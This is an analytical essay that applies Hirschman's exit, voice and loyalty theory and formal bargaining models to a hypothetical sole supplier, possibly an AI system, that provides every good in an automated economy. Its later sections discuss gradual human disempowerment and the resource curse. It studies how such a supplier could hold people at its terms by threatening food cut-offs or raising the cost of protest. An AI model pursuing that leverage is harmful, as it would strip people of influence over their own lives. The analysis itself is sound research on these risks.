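# Exit, voice and loyalty when one system supplies every good

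## Exit, voice and loyalty, and what a sole supplier changes

When a shop, a school or a government gets worse, the people who depend on it can leave or complain. The economist Albert Hirschman built a theory on that choice in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, calling leaving "exit" and complaining "voice". Political scientists, economists and students of migration still use these terms. Economists had long studied exit, because markets work through customers taking their money elsewhere, but had mostly left complaint to political scientists. Hirschman argued that both exit and voice can alert managers to a problem and give them a reason to fix it.

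Exit means withdrawing from the relationship, as when a customer changes brand, an employee resigns or a citizen emigrates. People who use voice stay and complain in the hope of improving matters, as Hirschman put it in *Exit, Voice, and the State*. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, voice ranges from "faint grumbling to violent protest", so both a letter to the manager and a riot count. Exit and voice do not exclude each other, as Hirschman (2008) noted in the dictionary entry *Exit and voice*. A boycott is on the border between the two, because customers stop buying but promise to return once the firm changes.

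Loyalty, the third term, affects both exit and voice. It is an attachment that keeps people in a declining organization longer than they would stay if they compared it dispassionately with the alternatives. While they stay, they may try to fix its problems, though loyalty can also keep them quiet.

### The Nigerian railways

Hirschman traced the book to a puzzle he met while studying development projects in the 1960s. Farmers in northern Nigeria grew peanuts some eight hundred miles from the ports of Lagos and Port Harcourt. Trains should be better than lorries at hauling a bulky crop that far, yet shippers switched to lorries. Hirschman was puzzled that the railways did not improve, since competition is supposed to discipline a firm that loses customers.

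Hirschman argued that losing shippers did the railway's managers little harm because the railway was a public enterprise and they could count on the national treasury to cover its losses. A public row might have harmed them, but the shippers with the most at stake, who would have made one, now had lorries and no longer needed to complain. Their exit reduced the complaints without punishing the railway as it would have punished a private firm. Hirschman suspected that the railway might have done better with its customers locked in, because they would then have protested until some politician acted.

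The dates are at least compatible with Hirschman's explanation. According to Railway Technology, a trade publication, the Nigerian Railway Corporation took over the network in 1955 and began a long decline as early as 1964. But Nigerian governments after independence also invested too little in the railways, and the growing road network reached places the trains did not. A railway short of money might have decayed whatever the peanut shippers did. Hirschman reasoned from one case he had observed and did not test his explanation against these others. The case is best taken as a clear illustration of how leaving changes nothing when the people who run the organization can do without those who leave.

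The shippers did reasonably well, since the lorries got their peanuts to port. So a way out can do two separate things. It can give people a floor, meaning a minimum that no supplier can push them below, because they would leave first. It can also give them leverage, meaning the ability to change what the supplier does by withholding something it wants or by harming it. In a competitive market one act does both. When a diner walks out of a bad restaurant, he gets a better dinner elsewhere and the owner loses the sale. In Nigeria the lorries gave shippers a floor but almost no leverage over the railway.

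### How much people protest, and how much protest changes

In chapter 3, Hirschman discussed organizations that people can hardly leave, such as the family, the state, the church and, in business, the pure monopoly. He argued that people turn to voice more as their chances to leave shrink, until, when they cannot leave at all, voice "must carry the entire burden" of alerting managers to their failures.

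In chapter 7, Hirschman added that managers take a complaint more seriously when they know the complainer could leave, even if nobody threatens to. The possibility of exit makes people less willing to use voice, but better able to use it effectively.

A closed exit can make voice both stronger and weaker, because the two claims concern different quantities. Chapter 3 is about how much people protest, and Chapter 7 is about how much their protest changes. A firm that receives a thousand angry letters a day and answers none of them faces a lot of voice with no effect. One mild remark from the customer who places half its orders may be enough to change a product. Hirschman himself reconciled the claims by saying that voice does best where people can leave but do not find it too easy or too attractive.

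A little arithmetic makes the fit visible. Let *e* stand for how easy it is to leave, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (effortless). Suppose that the amount of voice falls in a straight line as leaving gets easier, so that it equals 1 − *e*. Suppose also that the effect of each unit of voice rises in a straight line, from some value *f* when nobody can leave to 1 when anybody can. What protest achieves in total is then

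(1 − *e*) × (*f* + (1 − *f*)*e*)

Here *f* is the effect that voice keeps when there is no threat of leaving. If *f* is zero, protest achieves nothing at either extreme of *e* and most at the midpoint, *e* = 1/2, which is Hirschman's conclusion. If *f* is 1/4, the peak moves to *e* = 1/3, where the total is 1/3, and people who cannot leave at all still get 1/4. Once *f* reaches 1/2, locking everybody in produces the best result available, which is roughly what Hirschman suspected about the railway. The straight lines are only an illustration and are not based on data. The calculation shows that the disagreement is about *f*, because nearly everything depends on it for people with no way out.

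Scholars still disagree about something close to the size of *f*. *Taking Voice Seriously*, which Schoppa wrote fifty years after the book, describes recent work, some of it using formal models, that has led some writers to conclude that power comes only from being able to leave easily. On that view *f* is zero, and the way to help weak groups is to give them more suppliers to choose from. Schoppa objects that this work ignores how constrained exit itself prompts collective action and voice. It is less clear whether this objection, which concerns people who find it hard to leave, also applies to people who cannot leave at all. The bargaining model that links the chance to leave with the power of protest gives some reason to doubt that it does.

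The amount of voice is also uncertain. People with nowhere to go may protest more, as chapter 3 predicts, or they may give up. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (Hirschman, 1980), an essay that reconsiders the book of the same main title, gives one reason to expect protest. The book had treated voice as something people try to avoid because it takes time, effort and perhaps money. The American protests of 1970, after the invasion of Cambodia and the shootings at Kent State University, persuaded Hirschman that people sometimes value taking part for its own sake. He expected this mostly where the public interest is at stake. Customers who dislike the taste of a food product switch to another, but they speak up if the product is a health hazard. By that test, a supplier of necessities should face a good deal of voice when it fails.

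### One system that supplies everything

Suppose that a single system, the sole supplier, provides all the food, housing, energy, medical care and communication that the members of a society use. Machines do all the work, including repairing the machines and building new ones, so nobody earns a wage and people live on what the system allots to them. A government might run it, or a company, or an AI system that follows instructions or its own judgement. Who runs it matters a great deal for what protest can achieve, but in each case people can complain and have no other supplier to go to.

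Hirschman considered monopoly and thought that locked-in customers could be its best critics. The sole supplier differs from the monopolies he knew in ways that affect both how much customers use voice and what it achieves.

**No other good can replace what people lose.** A household that faces a single electricity company can heat with gas, insulate the walls, or put on a jumper and use less. Such substitutes limit how much a monopoly can profitably charge. In the standard formula, the markup that maximizes its profit, as a share of the price, equals 1 divided by the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by one percent. If sales fall by 4 percent, the best markup is a quarter of the price, and if they fall by 2 percent, it is half. Customers therefore restrain the company a little even without a rival to turn to.

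That restraint depends on somebody else selling the gas and the jumpers. When one system supplies every good, a person who switches from one good to another still has the same supplier. They can refuse one good or all of them, but refusing all of them means going without food.

Opponents of a sole supplier eat its food, meet in its buildings and organize over its network. By contrast, a peanut shipper with a grievance against the railway could write to a newspaper or visit a minister without depending on the railway for food. A sole supplier can raise or lower the costs of voice that Hirschman listed. It could raise them without arresting anyone, by delivering goods late, causing a network fault on the day of a march or moving an organizer to a flat in another town. Leon Trotsky made a version of this point in the 1930s about the Soviet Union, where he thought that opposing a state that was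 the only employer meant slow starvation.

Such a supplier could do this, though some never would. People may still stay silent merely because they know it could.

A sole supplier loses nothing when people quit or strike. Boycotts and strikes put pressure on an ordinary monopoly by temporarily withholding its customers' money and its employees' work, which it needs. A sole supplier has no employees, and if it uses money at all, its customers spend only what it gave them. When people refuse its goods, the goods stay in the warehouse and the supplier saves the resources it would have used to make more.

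The Nigerian railway's managers were partly in this position, since the treasury protected them from the loss of revenue. But the treasury depended on what Nigerians grew, dug up and traded, so the state still needed people even if the railway could lose a few shippers. In the automated economy, even an institution backing the supplier would not need people's output. A supplier might still mind losing people, because it cares about them or is instructed to keep them well. That concern would come from its aims, and people could not create it by withdrawing.

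The case is hypothetical, as no economy works this way today. Its assumptions are deliberately extreme, because a supplier that still needed a tenth of the workforce, or didn't control a few farms, would leave people some of the leverage that the case is meant to remove. The supplier need not be malicious. Hirschman wrote about decline through ordinary lapses in firms and public services whose managers may mean no harm, and the railway could decline simply because its managers were comfortable. A sole supplier could be generous by any historical standard and still house people in places they hate, or ration a treatment on grounds they reject.

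Voice has a different purpose when the supplier means well, because it can inform the supplier as well as put pressure on it. In his later essay reconsidering the theory, Hirschman discussed services such as day care, where demand has outrun knowledge of how to meet it and producers need educating as much as customers need protection. Customers can tell such a producer in detail what is wrong, but it learns very little if they leave silently. A well-meaning sole supplier would have reason to want that information. It is harder to say whether it would act on a complaint that it understood but disagreed with, and in that case customers' lack of leverage matters again.

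Some real arrangements partly resemble the sole supplier. In a company town the employer owned the houses and the store, but it needed the miners to dig. Oil-rich states can live on exports that few citizens help to produce, but those citizens can often emigrate and can buy foreign goods. The Soviet state owned nearly all the factories and shops, but it depended on its people's work, and they traded with one another on the black market. These cases supply most of the available evidence about protest under a dominant supplier. That evidence needs careful handling, since the protests that won something may have succeeded because the supplier still needed the protesters, or because some of them could still get out.

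## How the chance to leave gives protest bargaining power

For people with no way out, nearly everything depended on *f*, the effect protest still has without a threat of leaving. Asking what each side would have if they failed to agree makes it easier to see what determines *f*. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach (2006) studied this in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, using a short game between an organization's leaders and its members. He calls them a state and its citizens but means the game to fit any organization that people can leave, so the leaders can also be a supplier and the members the people it supplies.

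### The game, solved from the end

The two sides disagree about a policy x, which can take any value between 0 and 1. People get x and the supplier gets 1 − x. The policy might be the share of output that goes to households, or how much say residents have over where they live. If people leave, they get an exit payoff of q_C and the supplier gets q_L. Gehlbach assumes that q_C and q_L add up to less than 1, the total payoff from an agreement, so some value of x always leaves both sides better off than exit would. Economists call the amount that the two sides would lose through exit, 1 − q_C − q_L, the surplus.

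People first decide whether to organize, which imposes a burden w in time, effort and risk. If they organize, they negotiate x with the supplier and can still leave if the talks fail. If they don't organize, the supplier makes one offer, and they accept it or leave.

The way to solve such a game is to start from the last decision and work back. Disorganized people who face a single offer will stay as long as it gives them at least q_C. The supplier has no reason to offer more, so they get exactly

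x = q_C

For organized people, Gehlbach uses the solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, in which each side gets what it would have without an agreement plus half the surplus. People therefore get q_C + (1 − q_C − q_L)/2, which simplifies to

x = (1 + q_C − q_L)/2

That leaves the first decision. Organizing pays if the organized outcome, minus the cost w, is better than q_C. Subtracting q_C from both sides gives the condition

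w < (1 − q_C − q_L)/2

The right-hand side is half the surplus, which is exactly what organizing adds.

The floor and the leverage appear separately in these formulas. The floor is q_C, which even disorganized people get. The leverage is the loss people could inflict on the supplier by leaving. If the supplier held them at their floor, it would keep 1 − q_C, and if they then left, it would get only q_L. The loss is therefore 1 − q_C − q_L, and organized people turn half of it into better terms.

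Nobody leaves in this game, because the supplier always gives just enough to keep people. The number of departures is therefore a poor measure of how much power the chance to leave gives them.

### Why a better way out makes organizing less likely

Suppose q_C rises by 0.1, perhaps because a neighbouring country starts to admit migrants. Disorganized people gain the whole 0.1, since the supplier must match their new alternative. Organized people gain only 0.05, because their better alternative also shrinks the surplus they share with the supplier. Both groups are better off, but the gap between them has narrowed, so people have less reason to incur w.

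This result explains both of Hirschman's claims. A better exit strengthens people who have already organized (chapter 7) and makes others less likely to organize (chapter 3). Gehlbach also uses the result to answer the political scientists Helen Milner and Robert Keohane, who argued that owners of mobile capital can magnify their "voice" by threatening to move it. In Gehlbach's terms, the threat gives the owners more influence, meaning a policy closer to the one they want. They may get that policy without organizing or saying anything.

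A supplier can therefore lose by closing the border. Suppose q_C = 0.3, q_L = 0.1 and the organizing cost is 0.35. Organizing would add only 0.3, so people stay quiet and get 0.3, and the supplier keeps 0.7. If the supplier closes the border and q_C falls to 0, organizing adds 0.45, which exceeds the cost, so people organize and win a policy of 0.45. The supplier is left with 0.55 instead of 0.7.

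People are also worse off. Their policy has improved from 0.3 to 0.45, but organizing takes away 0.35, which leaves them with 0.1. Hirschman suspected that the Nigerian railway would have served its customers better if they had been locked in. Even if the service had improved, those customers could have been worse off after the burden of protesting. In the model, a worse exit option never makes people better off overall, and neither does loyalty that makes leaving unattractive.

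Gehlbach concludes that leaders whose interests conflict with their members' will always want to make organizing harder, but may or may not want to restrict exit. The risk of restricting exit depends on q_L. If q_L is 0.9, organizing can never add more than 0.05, whatever the value of q_C, so a supplier can restrict exit without much fear that people will organize.

A high q_L discourages organizing because it weakens people who organize, while those who don't organize get q_C either way. Gehlbach's example is Russia in the 1990s, where many workers quietly put up with long pay delays. The delays were concentrated among employers that dominated their local labour markets and had little to fear if workers quit. Workers could foresee that such an employer would concede little, and Gehlbach thinks this partly explains why they did not organize. They may also have lacked strong unions or savings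 to live on during a strike, which the model would represent as a high w.

### Four cases

The table applies the formulas to four pairs of payoffs. The first two suppliers need the people they supply, and the other two can largely do without them.

| Exit payoff q_C | Supplier's payoff without them q_L | Organized outcome | Unorganized outcome | Organizing pays if w is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
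| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.3 | 0.025 |

In the first row, people have a tolerable alternative and the supplier would suffer without them, which is roughly the position of skilled workers in a tight labour market. The alternative sets the least they will accept, the supplier's need for them gives them bargaining power, and organizing doubles what they get.

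In the second row, people have nowhere worth going, and the supplier would have nothing without them. They have no floor, so they get nothing if they are disorganized, but they get half if they organize. A bad exit therefore does not by itself make protest weak. As Schoppa objects, people with poor exits have more to gain here from acting together than people with good ones, and the threshold for organizing is the highest in the table.

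In the third row only q_L has changed, from 0 to 0.9, and the organized outcome falls from a half to a twentieth. Of the four rows, this one is closest to a sole supplier. People can organize perfectly, agree on every demand and still win almost nothing, because the supplier keeps nearly everything it values even without them. In the earlier arithmetic *f* was a fixed number, but here it depends on how much the supplier needs the people. Schoppa's objection is much weaker when the supplier doesn't need them.

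The fourth supplier is also fairly independent, but the people it serves have a good alternative. Organizing adds only 0.025, so their leverage is negligible and almost nobody would organize. They still get at least 0.3, six times what the best-organized people in the third row can win. A good exit payoff guarantees people a minimum even when the supplier would lose little if they left, just as the lorries guaranteed one for the peanut shippers.

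This protection is limited, because the supplier will match an exit payoff only while doing so leaves it better off than letting people go. If q_L in the last row rose above 0.7, the supplier would do better to let people leave than to give them 0.3 to stay, and the surplus the model depends on would be gone. They could then get 0.3 only by leaving, which would require a place outside that would take them.

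The numbers are shares of what the two sides dispute and don't measure living standards. If a supplier produces enough, people with a twentieth of the total might live very comfortably, but they would have had almost no part in deciding how they lived.

### When breakdown means a standoff

In Gehlbach's game, people leave if talks fail, even in the rows where q_C is 0. Leaving is worth nothing to them in those rows, but they can still do it, and the supplier in the second row concedes half because it fears they will. People who depend on one system for every good cannot leave. If they fail to agree with the supplier, they go on living in its flats and eating whatever it sends while the dispute continues.

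Hall and Milgrom (2007), in *The Limited Influence of Unemployment on the Wage Bargain*, use negotiations between General Motors and the United Auto Workers to show why a threat to leave for good may not be credible. The union never seriously considers having all its members resign, and the company doesn't consider dismissing them all. Either step would hurt the side that took it more than a poor deal would, so neither side believes the other would do it. Each can credibly threaten only a strike or a lockout. The wage then depends on what each side loses while the dispute lasts, which is why the union builds up a strike fund and the company builds up stocks of cars. Hall and Milgrom conclude that a law making it costlier for the company to dismiss its workers during a stoppage should have no effect on the wage.

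Earlier models of marriage assumed that husband and wife would divorce if they failed to agree. *Separate Spheres Bargaining and the Marriage Market* (Lundberg and Pollak, 1993) instead assumes that they would stay in an uncooperative marriage in which each keeps to a traditional role. In this model, it can matter whether the state pays a benefit to the mother or to the father, even for couples who stay together, because the payment changes what each would control if cooperation stopped.

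The correction to Gehlbach's formula is small on paper. Write d_C for what people get during a standoff and d_L for what the supplier gets, and put them where q_C and q_L stood. Organized people then get

x = (1 + d_C − d_L)/2

and organizing pays if w is below (1 − d_C − d_L)/2. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, give this rule for bargaining during a strike. They also explain what becomes of the exit payoff. It has no influence on the bargain unless it is better than what a person would get by bargaining, and in that case the person gets the exit payoff and no more.

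So in a standoff the exit payoff only sets a minimum on what people get. Suppose both sides get nothing while a dispute lasts, so organized people can expect 0.5. Raising q_C from 0 to 0.3 does not improve their terms, whereas in Gehlbach's version it would add 0.15. Now suppose the supplier loses little from the dispute, with d_L at 0.9 and d_C at 0.05. Bargaining alone would bring people only 0.075, so an exit worth 0.3 quadruples what they get.

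The rule also applies to the supplier, and there it works against people. A supplier that would have 0.9 after abandoning them will not settle for less than 0.9, which leaves them at most 0.1, however painful the standoff is for the supplier. If the supplier had no scruples about cutting them off, a strike that shut down half its operations would only make it prefer to do so sooner.

Some evidence favours the standoff reading. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested two predictions in the laboratory. One treats exit payoffs as what people fall back on when talks fail, and the other ignores them unless a bargainer would really go elsewhere. The second did better. *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment* (Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues) examined four large reforms of Austrian unemployment benefit, which changed what workers would have without a job. The usual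 formula implies that wages should rise by 24 to 48 cents for every extra dollar of benefit. They rose by less than one cent, and the data rule out a rise of more than three cents. One possible explanation is that few workers would really quit over a wage dispute. Another is that many employers don't bargain over pay with individuals, in which case the Austrian results are weak evidence about how organized groups fare.

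People also respond less to the payoffs than the formula implies. In experiments, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, gave pairs of subjects a sum to divide and varied what each would get if they failed to agree. Subjects responded about half as much as theory predicts to both their own fallback and their opponent's. If that held for the third row of the table, people would get about 0.275 instead of 0.05. But Anbarci and Feltovich could explain their main results by supposing that bargainers care about each other's payoffs. People facing a sole supplier could count on the larger share only if the supplier, or whoever directs it, also cared how they fared.

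### Who can afford to wait

A standoff hurts one side more than the other, which an equal split leaves out. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein describe bargainers who take turns making offers and lose something with each delay. When offers follow each other quickly, the more patient side gets more of the surplus. If delay hurts people nine times as much as it hurts the supplier, relative to what each stands to gain, people get a tenth of the surplus. Gehlbach notes that replacing the half with any positive share leaves his conclusions qualitatively the same. The directions of the effects do stay the same, but their sizes change a good deal. With a tenth instead of a half, the people in the second row, whose supplier depends on them entirely, would win 0.1.

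General Motors workers could at least build their strike fund from wages the company could not take back. People in the automated economy would have to stockpile goods from the supplier, which would know how much it had delivered. A full freezer raises d_C for a few weeks.

The supplier can also make a standoff worse on purpose. Nash analysed this in 1953 by letting each side first commit itself to what it would do if talks failed. Since organized people get (1 + d_C − d_L)/2, the supplier gains from any threat that lowers d_C by more than it lowers d_L. Suppose a standoff would give people 0.3 and the supplier 0.5, so that people settle for 0.4. The supplier then threatens to stop food deliveries to the districts involved, which would reduce people's standoff payoff to 0 and its own by 0.1 through damage and disorder. People now settle for 0.3, and the supplier never has to carry out the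 threat. This works only if people believe the threat. They would have more reason to believe it from a supplier that has stopped deliveries before than from one whose rules forbid it, and such a rule would be worth more to them than a larger ration.

### A supplier that sets the terms alone

This assumes that the supplier needs an agreement. In Gehlbach's game, it does, because a policy takes effect only if people stay. If nobody can leave, the supplier can impose any policy without an agreement.

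Suppose that it imposes a policy x₀ and keeps it in force while people object. During the standoff people get x₀ and the supplier gets 1 − x₀. Those are now the standoff payoffs, and they add up to exactly 1, so there is no surplus. The formula gives organized people

x = (1 + x₀ − (1 − x₀))/2 = x₀

People who cannot leave gain nothing by protesting, so the highest cost at which organizing is worthwhile is 0. If their supplier is generous, they may have a high x₀, the amount they receive without protest, and be well off in that sense, but they have no means of raising it.

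Protest can change this only by making the standoff worse for the supplier than the imposed policy would otherwise be. Say that a protest costs the supplier an amount k and costs the protesters c for as long as it lasts. The standoff payoffs become x₀ − c and 1 − x₀ − k, and the organized outcome becomes

x = x₀ + (k − c)/2

Organizing a protest is worthwhile if w is below (k − c)/2. With x₀ at 0.2, a protest in which the supplier loses 0.1 and the protesters lose 0.04 would win 0.03, so organizing it is worthwhile if w is less than that. A protest that hurts the protesters more than the supplier wins nothing, and they would do better not to start. People's leverage now comes entirely from k. Their need for the goods matters only through c, and the supplier's good intentions matter only through x₀ and how much it minds unrest.

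The supplier may also lose something by imposing a policy, which gives people a little more bargaining power. Powell's *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power* (1996) studies bargainers who can each stop talking and try to force a settlement, as a litigant does by going to court or a state by going to war. The attempt succeeds with some probability, and both sides lose something by it. In the simplest version, the supplier is certain to prevail, both sides know it, and the supplier would lose 0.02 of a total of 1 by enforcing its policy. It will then accept any deal that gives it at least 0.98, so people can hold out for the 0.02 that it would lose through enforcement.

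Hall and Milgrom's account of wages assumes that an employer cannot ignore a worker's counteroffer, which is why the worker gets part of the surplus. Bargaining theorists have generally doubted that anyone can make a credible final offer, because the other side can dismiss the threat unless carrying it out would be in the threatener's interest. A car company that refuses to talk to a striking union loses production every day, but a supplier that loses nothing by enforcing x₀ also loses nothing by refusing to talk, so people have every reason to believe that its offer is final.

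### What the model leaves out

Gehlbach assumes that people are identical, and he lists this among the main assumptions to relax. Real people differ in how much they would lose by leaving and in how likely they are to organize. A supplier that can tell them apart can let those most likely to organize leave, as East Germany did with some of its vocal opponents, or give them better terms than their neighbours. The table would then overstate what organized people get, since it assumes the supplier must offer everyone the same terms. A sole supplier would be well placed to discriminate this way because it already decides each household's deliveries separately.

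Both sides also know all the payoffs, which is why nobody in the game ever leaves or strikes. Without that knowledge, people may wrongly guess that a supplier needs them. In Powell's game each side knows only its own cost of forcing a settlement, so one side can ask for too much and provoke the other into using force. He finds that, if neither side minds risk, the use of force does not become less likely as the gap widens between what force would bring and what ordinary bargaining would. That gap could be very wide for people facing a sole supplier, because ordinary bargaining might promise them half and force would leave them with next to nothing.

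The model gives protest a single cost, w, and assumes that people manage to organize whenever this would make them all better off, which Gehlbach calls the key assumption. In practice, everyone on the ration gets the improvement, so each person can hope that others will do the protesting, and people may fail to organize even when w is well below the threshold. But if people value protest for its own sake, as Hirschman came to think they sometimes do, w may be close to zero or even negative. Many people might then protest even in the third row of the table, where the most they can win is 0.05. The threshold predicts how much people protest only under Gehlbach's assumption, but the organized outcome still gives the most that protest could achieve.

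The game also leaves out voice as a source of information, because people get x and the supplier gets 1 − x, so the two sides disagree about everything. Gehlbach acknowledges that people may know things their leaders don't, and that leaders with no conflict of interest could simply ask, the way Ed Koch asked New Yorkers how he was doing when he was mayor. A well-meaning supplier might ask even if q_L were 0.99, and the formulas would then apply only to what was still in dispute after it had listened.

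## When the supplier does not need the people it supplies

In Gehlbach's model, organized people win a share of what the supplier would lose without them, so they win almost nothing from a supplier that would lose almost nothing. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) uses a different game, in which protest wins nothing unless people have somewhere better to go and the government would be worse off without them.

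### A game with two conditions

The game begins after a government has taken something worth 1 from a citizen, perhaps by raising a tax or removing a civil right. She can leave, which gives her E while the government keeps the 1. She can put up with the loss, which gives her 0, and the government then keeps the 1 and her continued support, worth L. Or she can protest, which lowers her payoff by c. The government then either returns what it took or ignores her, and if it ignores her, she chooses again between leaving and staying.

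Leaving here includes emigrating, moving savings abroad, working less and voting for someone else. Clark and colleagues use "loyalty" to mean staying and accepting the loss. Hirschman used the word to mean an attachment, but the people in this game accept the loss because they can do nothing about it.

The analysis again starts with the last decision, where a citizen whom the government has ignored leaves if E is above 0 and otherwise stays. If she would stay, the government has her support whatever it does, so it ignores her and also keeps the benefit, worth 1. If she would leave, it can either return the benefit and keep her support, worth L, or keep the benefit and lose her, so it returns the benefit only if L is greater than 1. Clark and colleagues call a government dependent on the citizen if L is greater than 1 and autonomous if L is 1 or less.

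The citizen can work all this out before she protests, which gives the following outcomes.

| | Dependent government (L > 1) | Autonomous government (L ≤ 1) |
|---|---|---|
| She has somewhere better to go (E > 0) | She protests and gets the benefit back, or leaves at once if E is above 1 − c | She leaves without protesting |
| She has nowhere better to go (E ≤ 0) | She stays, says nothing and loses the benefit | She stays, says nothing and loses the benefit |

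Suppose that leaving is worth 0.3 to a citizen and protesting costs her 0.2. If her support is worth 1.5 to the government, it will return the benefit to keep her, so she protests and ends up with 0.8. If her support is worth only 0.6, the government would rather keep the benefit, which is worth 1, and she leaves at once with 0.3, since protesting first would cut that to 0.1. In this second case, being able to leave guarantees her 0.3 but gives her no influence over the government.

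In Gehlbach's game, people leave if talks fail, so even those with nowhere better to go could win half from a supplier that fully depends on them. In Clark and colleagues' model they win nothing, because a citizen with no better alternative stays after a refusal and goes on contributing. Clark and colleagues also assume that a protest has done all its damage by the time the government answers, so the damage cannot affect the answer. It could if the protest went on hurting the government until it gave way.

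In a longer version of the model, the government also decides whether to take the benefit at all. A government that depends on people who could leave doesn't take it, because it would have to give it back or lose them, so nobody protests. People may therefore be quiet either because the government avoids provoking them or because they are too weak for protest to work. Most observers thought the East German regime was stable and fairly independent of its citizens until Hungary opened its border with Austria in May 1989. Once East Germans could leave, they protested in large numbers and the regime gave way, which Clark and colleagues take to show that it had needed them all along.

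In this game, the one hope for people with nowhere to go is that a government unsure whether they could leave will give in to a bluff. A sole supplier would be hard to bluff, since it would know that nobody else was supplying them.

A supplier may also depend on only some of the people it supplies. Between 1876 and 1929, Mexican governments looked after the industries that relied on advanced technology and skilled people, who could have gone elsewhere, while they preyed on the rest of the population. A supplier that still needed a few hundred engineers would have reason to please them.

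### What rulers have needed from people

L stands for everything a government gets from the people who stay, so its size depends on what they supply. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that the need for what people supply has done more than voting or consumer choice to keep economies and states serving them. They suggest this need is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived in a society without it.

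A supplier most obviously needs people for their work. Payments for labour have stayed at about 60 percent of American output for more than a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent, so the American economy consists largely of workers making things for other workers. Carvalho (2025, *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*) adds that owners who needed skilled and healthy workers had a strong interest in schools and hospitals. European elites of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries also gave up wealth and power to prevent riots and strikes that would have stopped the factories. Full automation would remove both motives.

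Governments have needed taxes too. Clark and colleagues apply their game to an investor who has been paying a low tax rate when the government raises it. She needs a year to move her money, so the government can collect the high rate once and then nothing, or the low rate every year. If the rates are 50 and 20 percent, the government does better by going back to 20 percent as long as it values a dollar of next year's revenue at more than 60 cents today. By the seventeenth century, English monarchs faced wool producers and merchants whose wealth was easier to move and hide than land, and the crown had to listen to them to keep its revenue coming.

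Full automation would leave people with no wages to tax. Kulveit and colleagues expect that states funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent their citizens. Carvalho points out that income tax revenue would shrink just as more people needed support, so a government would have to bargain with AI companies, which would gain a say in what it paid for. On his account, the government would depend on those companies for revenue and no longer on most of its citizens. A government that owned the machines itself would not depend on the companies either.

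Rulers have also relied on soldiers and officials, which might protect people who have lost all economic value. The person ordered to clear a square or stop a district's rations may have a sister in the district, and can refuse, warn people or lose the paperwork. Carvalho expects capable AI and humanoid robots to break the link between a country's military power and the size of its population. Machines would refuse an order only if somebody had designed them to, so if they replaced soldiers and officials, this protection would depend on whoever designed them.

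Last, rulers need information, which they have gathered from complaints, votes, prices, tax returns and local officials. A system that delivered everything could directly observe what people took and what they threw away. It would be less able to observe their reasons, which they could keep to themselves, but only a supplier that wanted to please them would need to know those. Even an indifferent ruler benefits from knowing who might rebel, and an automated supplier could collect more of this information without informers.

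These dependencies could disappear without anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues describe firms and governments replacing people one decision at a time, because those that keep slower, costlier humans lose ground to those that don't. People might try to protect their position through politics, but the companies that profited from replacing them would have more and more money to influence it. Drago and Laine (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *The Intelligence Curse* by comparing AI with oil.

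These arguments are about incentives, and their proponents hedge them to different degrees. Carvalho describes his scenario as a tail risk. Drago said in an interview on the podcast Limitless that governments and companies would not necessarily stop caring about ordinary people if they lost the incentive to care. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped while some jobs still needed people, those people would keep some leverage. This is a good reason to doubt that the sole supplier will ever exist, but it doesn't show how people would fare if it did.

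### Oil states as a test

*The Intelligence Curse* argues that powerful actors with human-level AI would stop investing in ordinary people, much as resource-rich states neglect citizens whose work they do not tax. The comparison with oil states offers something closer to evidence. If states are more answerable to citizens they need, oil states should be less answerable than other states of similar wealth.

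*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) examines data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. It measures reliance on oil by the value of fuel exports as a share of national output, which was 46 percent in Kuwait and 13 percent in Norway in the mid-1990s. States that relied more on oil were more authoritarian, both in the Middle East and elsewhere. Other minerals had a similar effect, but farm exports did not. This is what one would expect if a state's need for its people matters, because farming employs many people and its earnings mostly go to private growers before the state collects any.

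Ross considered three explanations and found at least limited support for each. Oil money may let governments keep taxes low and hand out favours, it may pay for stronger security forces, or it may bring growth without the social changes that usually lead to democracy. Only the point about taxes involves rulers needing their people less. Favours and security forces are ways to deal with unrest, and a ruler who had nothing to fear from unrest would not spend money on them. Part of what Ross found may therefore come from rulers whose people could still harm them.

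The case studies he reviews disagree about whether taxation makes rulers more accountable. After the discovery of oil, the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar became less accountable to the merchants. In Jordan, foreign aid and money sent home by workers abroad fell, and demands for representation then grew stronger in the 1980s. But the political scientist John Waterbury found little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand an account of how governments spent the money. Heavy taxes there led to revolts, especially in the countryside, but not to pressure for democracy.

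The statistics are also in dispute. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) objected that earlier studies covered short periods and mostly compared different countries. Kuwait differs from Denmark in many ways besides its oil, and any of them might explain its politics. The causation could also run the other way, since a dictatorship that ruins its other industries will rely more on oil. Haber and Menaldo collected data going back to 1800 and compared each country with itself over time, so that lasting differences between countries do not affect the result. Andersen and Ross, in their reply, summarize the study as finding no evidence of a resource curse. In Latin America the pattern may even be reversed. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports Thad Dunning's finding that the region's oil-rich countries have been more democratic on average than their neighbours,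 and that its dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies.

Clark and colleagues accept that there is an oil curse but define it more narrowly. Their game implies that the curse depends on how much of a government's revenue comes from oil, since a country can have a great deal of oil and still raise most of its revenue from taxes. They also expect oil to keep dictatorships in place but not to bring down democracies. Norway, Britain, Canada and the United States had firm democratic institutions before the oil money arrived, and those institutions limited how governments could spend it.

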